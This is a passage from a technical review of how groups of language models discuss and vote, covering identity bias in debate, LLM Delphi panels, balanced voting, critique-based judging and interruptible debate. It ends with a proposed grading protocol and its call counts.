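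In a typical discussion, the prompt tells a model which answer is its own and which came from others. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested prompts that leave this out. Each group had five copies of one model, and each copy saw its own previous answer and one other copy's.

Their mathematical model treats a copy's opinion as an amount of belief in each possible answer. The chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total belief. After reading, the copy adds one weight to its own previous answer and another to its peer's. When the two answers differ, conformity is the chance of switching to the peer's answer and obstinacy is the chance of repeating one's own. The difference between them is

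conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief after the update.

Suppose a copy has 6 units of belief in answer A and 4 in answer B. It previously answered A, and its peer answered B. If it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 5, it has 7 units for A and 9 for B. Conformity is 9/16, obstinacy is 7/16, and the difference is 0.125. If the copy can't tell which answer is its own, it should give both the same weight, say 3. It then has 9 units for A and 7 for B, and the difference is −0.125.

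Choi and colleagues call the gap between these two differences, here 0.25, the Identity Bias Coefficient. It equals the extra weight on the peer divided by total belief, if hiding the names doesn't change the total. The coefficient is positive when knowing whose answer is whose shifts a copy towards its peer's answer, and negative when it shifts the copy towards its own.

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 tested combinations of five models and four question sets. The table shows the results for questions from a medical exam.

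| Model | Names shown: switched to peer / kept own | Names hidden: switched to peer / kept own | Identity Bias Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% | −0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% | 0.41 |
| Qwen-32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% | 0.20 |

One question was about a baby with persistent diarrhoea after an infection. A copy had correctly answered that the baby temporarily lacked the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also attributed the diarrhoea to milk sugar but chose fructose intolerance as its answer. The first copy kept the right answer when the names were hidden, but when they were shown, it repeated its correct reasoning and then switched to the peer's answer.

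On the medical questions, hiding the names cut the rate at which copies of Qwen-32B gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64%, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer fell by only 15%. Yet accuracy across the tests hardly changed. Choi and colleagues prove that their model predicts this. If all the copies start with the same beliefs, each answer gains belief in proportion to how likely it already was, so on average the discussion does not change the probability of the right answer.

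The coefficient may also reflect an order effect. The standard prompt always put the copy's own answer first and the peer's last, but the anonymous prompt put them in random order. Zhang and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in this experiment, strongly favours the answer placed last. Some of what looks like deference to a peer could therefore be a preference for the last position. Randomising the order while keeping the names would separate the two effects.

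Hiding participants' names still leaves the order of their answers and the number who gave each answer visible. In a sequential discussion, the first speaker still influences everything that follows, and in any list some answer comes last. Hiding names may even make a wrong answer more persuasive, since an earlier experiment found that wrong answers led models to change their own answers more often when no speaker was named.

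Hiding the names needs no extra calls, but it removes information. A reader who doesn't know who gave each answer can't give the most reliable participant more weight or discount two answers from copies of one model. Choi and colleagues tested for this loss by giving one copy of a model the role of a doctor and another the role of a general assistant. Hiding the names reduced conformity to each by a third. But the "doctor" was no better at the medical questions than the "assistant", so the names hid no real difference in expertise.

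The bias also grew in the second round of discussion. The effect of group size is less clear. According to the paper's main text, the bias can build up with more peers, but in the group-size experiment, Qwen-7B showed less of it with four disagreeing peers than with one.

### Delphi panels of models

A Delphi panel combines independent first answers, simultaneous rounds and anonymity. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built one from language models. Five copies of a model, each with a different professional role, estimate a quantity and explain their reasoning. Another model, the mediator, summarises the estimates and main arguments without attributing them. The five then revise their estimates, and a program takes the mean or median. Two rounds take eleven model calls per question, compared with five for a plain average.

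Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on known quantities, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The panel predicted one agent's success rate after seeing the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply predicting the other agents' average. However, these panels answered only once, with no summary and no revision, so the test shows that the models could estimate well but does not show whether Delphi feedback helped.

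They did use two rounds when repeating three studies of human experts. In one, about ransomware, the feedback reduced the average difference between roles on the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5. The difference between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 in the same role hardly changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4, unsurprisingly, since each panel ran on a single model and never saw the other panel's estimates. But a user who saw only one panel's final answers would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by the disagreement between models.

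Most of a panel can also start from the same wrong number, as happened on one question about ransom payments. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but in both panels four of the five experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Discussion was unlikely to correct the mistake because nearly everyone had made it. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

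Assigning roles seems to add little diversity. In another of the studies, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical forecasters, and the estimates moved by only two or three points. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Such a panel probably produces far fewer than 50 distinct opinions.

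Panellists who receive a summary no longer read a list of answers, but the mediator does, and any bias it has towards the first or last answer could enter the summary. A program that computes the average has no such bias. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) based its later questions only on the mean answers, partly to avoid recency bias in long texts. With only the means, however, panellists do not see the arguments behind the outlying answers.

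### Keeping the vote count level

Sometimes people have to vote aloud, for example because the public should know who supported what. *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) proposes a way to do this that prevents either side from building an early lead. The chair asks for one volunteer to vote for option A, then one for option B, and continues to alternate. When nobody volunteers for an option, all the remaining votes go to the other one.

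They study the procedure in a simple model where each voter has a private view between 0 and 1. Option A is at 0.25 and option B is at 0.75, so views up to 0.5 favour A and higher views favour B. Each voter averages her own view with the mean of the votes so far, then votes for the option nearer to the result. In one example, five voters have private views of 0.18, 0.48, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.76, so three of them favour B.

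If they vote in the order 0.48, 0.76, 0.18, 0.58, 0.59 and weight the group's view and their own equally, A wins 4 to 1. After three votes, A leads 2 to 1. The voter at 0.58 then averages her view with the group's, 0.417, gets 0.498, and chooses A. If the last two voters swap places, the voter at 0.59 gets 0.503 and chooses B, which ties the count at 2 to 2. The last voter also chooses B, so B wins 3 to 2.

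Under the balanced procedure, B wins even if the chair calls for A first. One of the two A supporters votes, and then the voter at 0.76, the only one willing to vote for B at that point, ties the count at 1 to 1. The second A supporter votes next, and the voter at 0.59 is then willing to vote for B, which makes it 2 to 2. No A supporters remain, so the last vote goes to B.

Boyer-Kassem and Imbert prove that everyone who volunteers in this way votes sincerely. The procedure still favours whichever option the chair calls first, since that option can win without majority support but can't lose with it. They consider two ways to choose the first option. A coin toss treats the options equally but gives a small minority a 50% chance of going first. Letting a randomly chosen voter's stated opinion decide makes it more likely that the majority goes first, unless she is too intimidated to answer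 honestly. In simulations, both versions distorted fewer decisions than a random speaking order when the pressure to conform was low or moderate. Under extreme pressure, the coin toss did worse than random order and asking a random voter did about as well.

That work did not test the procedure on people or language models. The procedure is also less useful for models. At each step, the program would have to ask every remaining model whether it will vote for the current option, which could take 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 calls for five voters. Five separate calls would give a secret ballot with no pressure, and the program could publish the votes afterwards.

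### One critique instead of a debate

A debate with fewer turns has fewer points where turn order can matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how much of a debate is necessary. One model answered a programming or logic problem, and a critic read the answer and agreed or disagreed with it. In the full version, both then argued in two rounds of simultaneous speeches. A weaker model decided whether the answer was correct.

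In three of the five pairs of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the answer's author. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. When the judge in those pairs saw only the critic's opening position, it reached the same verdict as after the full debate 94–99% of the time. The later speeches made no measurable difference, so three model calls (an answer, a critique and a verdict) gave almost the full benefit.

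In the short version, the author couldn't reply to the critic. Letting the author reply seldom changed the verdict, which is some evidence that the last word had little value in these debates. But the experiment didn't reverse the roles or let the two sides take turns replying to each other. The judge could also check the answer for itself, whereas a judge in Kovařík and Carey's model depends on the debaters to reveal the facts.

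A critique helps only if the critic recognises errors better than the judge does and the judge checks the criticism. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, neither condition held. One of the judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It seems to have mostly decided whether to believe the critic instead. The experiment covered only verdicts, so longer debates might still be useful for training the debaters.

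### Letting models decide when to speak

When models speak in a fixed order, one that notices a mistake may have to wait while others build on it. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) tested two alternatives with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, every copy rates how urgently it needs to speak, and the one with the highest rating goes next. The second also shows the speaker's message one sentence at a time and lets another copy interrupt, which discards the rest of the message.

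The researchers chose 1,000 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so they could control how many copies began with the right answer. Each copy saw the others' initial answers and reasons.

| Turn order | Right after discussion, one copy right at the start | Right after discussion, two copies right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| By urgency | 43.7% | 73.8% |
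| By urgency, with interruptions | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The fixed order was unfavourable because the copies with wrong answers always spoke first. A random order would probably have done better, so the table overstates the benefit of choosing speakers by urgency. The comparison of urgency with and without interruptions doesn't have this problem, and it shows that interrupting added more than five points.

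When two copies started with the right answer, a vote without discussion would always have been right, but even with the best discussion, about a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. Discussion helped when only one copy was right. A group that usually starts with a correct majority might therefore do better to vote without discussion.

The instructions told copies to feel more urgency when they disagreed with the apparent majority, which has a similar purpose to the balanced vote. Interruptions corrected a listener about twice as often as they misled one, but late interruptions were less reliable. The method also takes a lot of compute because each listening copy writes a new plan after every sentence. The limit on discussion length, about 500 tokens (short pieces of text), does not count those plans.

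Another policy lets a judge influence the speaking order. In one version of Zargari Marandi's experiment, a separate model ranked the three speakers after the first round. Higher-ranked speakers were more likely to speak early in the second round, and the lowest-ranked had to stay silent. The forecasts moved closer together than under any other protocol. But leaving out one of three forecasts can reduce the spread even if the other two stay the same, and closer forecasts are not necessarily more accurate.

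### What each design blocks

| Design | Reading order | Speaking order | Early answers on display | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent first answers | Still matters if models later read a list | Blocked for first answers | Blocked for first answers | People and models |
| Simultaneous turns | Still matters from the second round | Blocked within a round | Blocked in the first round only | People and models |
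| Random order | Fair on average | Fair on average | Fair on average | Models, mostly as judges |
| Hidden names | Not blocked | Not blocked | Hides only whose answers they are | Models |
| Delphi panel | Moves to the mediator | Blocked within a round | Shown as a summary after the first round | People; on models, little test of the feedback |
| Balanced vote | Not relevant | Reduced | Reduced | Proofs and simulations |
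| Single critique | Not blocked | Fewer turns, but the critic still goes second | Blocked if the judge sees no other verdicts | Models |
| Interruptions | Not blocked | Wrong speeches can end early | Not blocked | One small model |

No design in the table blocks all three routes. Making every step simultaneous would be a mistake, because a critic has to see an answer before finding a flaw in it. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge also made fewer errors when the debaters took turns than when they argued simultaneously.

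That advantage applies to arguments, but a vote that follows another vote adds no objection or evidence of its own and may only repeat the first. A protocol can therefore let critics respond to answers while having judges vote independently.

### Five models grade a disputed answer

Suppose five models have to decide whether a proof is correct. The proof contains an error, and if each model graded it alone, three would reject it and two would accept it.

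In a simple round-robin, each grader reads everything said so far and gives a verdict. Three rounds take 15 calls. The two graders who would accept the proof happen to speak first. If the others behave like the engineers in the cascade model, they follow the first two, and the proof passes five to none. The later rounds don't help because nobody mentions the error.

Shuffling the speakers would make it unlikely that the group wrongly accepts the proof. The group makes that mistake only when the two mistaken graders speak first, which happens in one of the ten possible arrangements of the graders' views. If the graders were more deferential and copied the first speaker, four of the ten arrangements would lead to the wrong verdict.

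A better protocol could work as follows:

1. Each grader gives a verdict and a reason in a separate call. This takes five calls and produces a vote of three to two for rejection.
2. Because the graders disagree, a critic from another developer examines the proof and names the most serious flaw it can find. This takes one call.
3. The program picks one reason for accepting and one for rejecting, removes the names, and gives them to each grader with the critique, in a random order for each grader. It does not reveal the earlier vote. The graders vote again in five separate calls, and the majority decides.

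The new protocol takes 11 calls instead of the round-robin's 15 and reduces the number of messages read from 105 to 15. In the round-robin, each speaker reads every earlier message, from none for the first speaker to 14 for the last. In the new protocol, five graders read three messages each. The calls within each stage can also run at the same time, so the group waits for three stages instead of 15. Having every grader vote twice, once with the material in each order, would add five calls and show which verdicts depend on reading order.

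Hiding the first vote withholds a three-to-two split that would be useful evidence if the graders were independent, though it is weaker evidence if they are copies of one model. Agreement among copies is also weaker evidence, so a unanimous first vote shouldn't always end the process. The developer could send a small random sample of unanimous cases to the critic and stop after five calls in the rest.

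Researchers have tested parts of this protocol but not all of it together. The critique is probably the most useful part of the second stage. A capable critic may notice something that all five graders missed, whereas reading one another's reasons did not make the majority more accurate in Hao and colleagues' experiment. A developer with a smaller budget could skip the first vote and give the graders the critique immediately, which would take six calls in total. The critic would then influence every verdict, and the developer would have no independent answers for measuring that influence.
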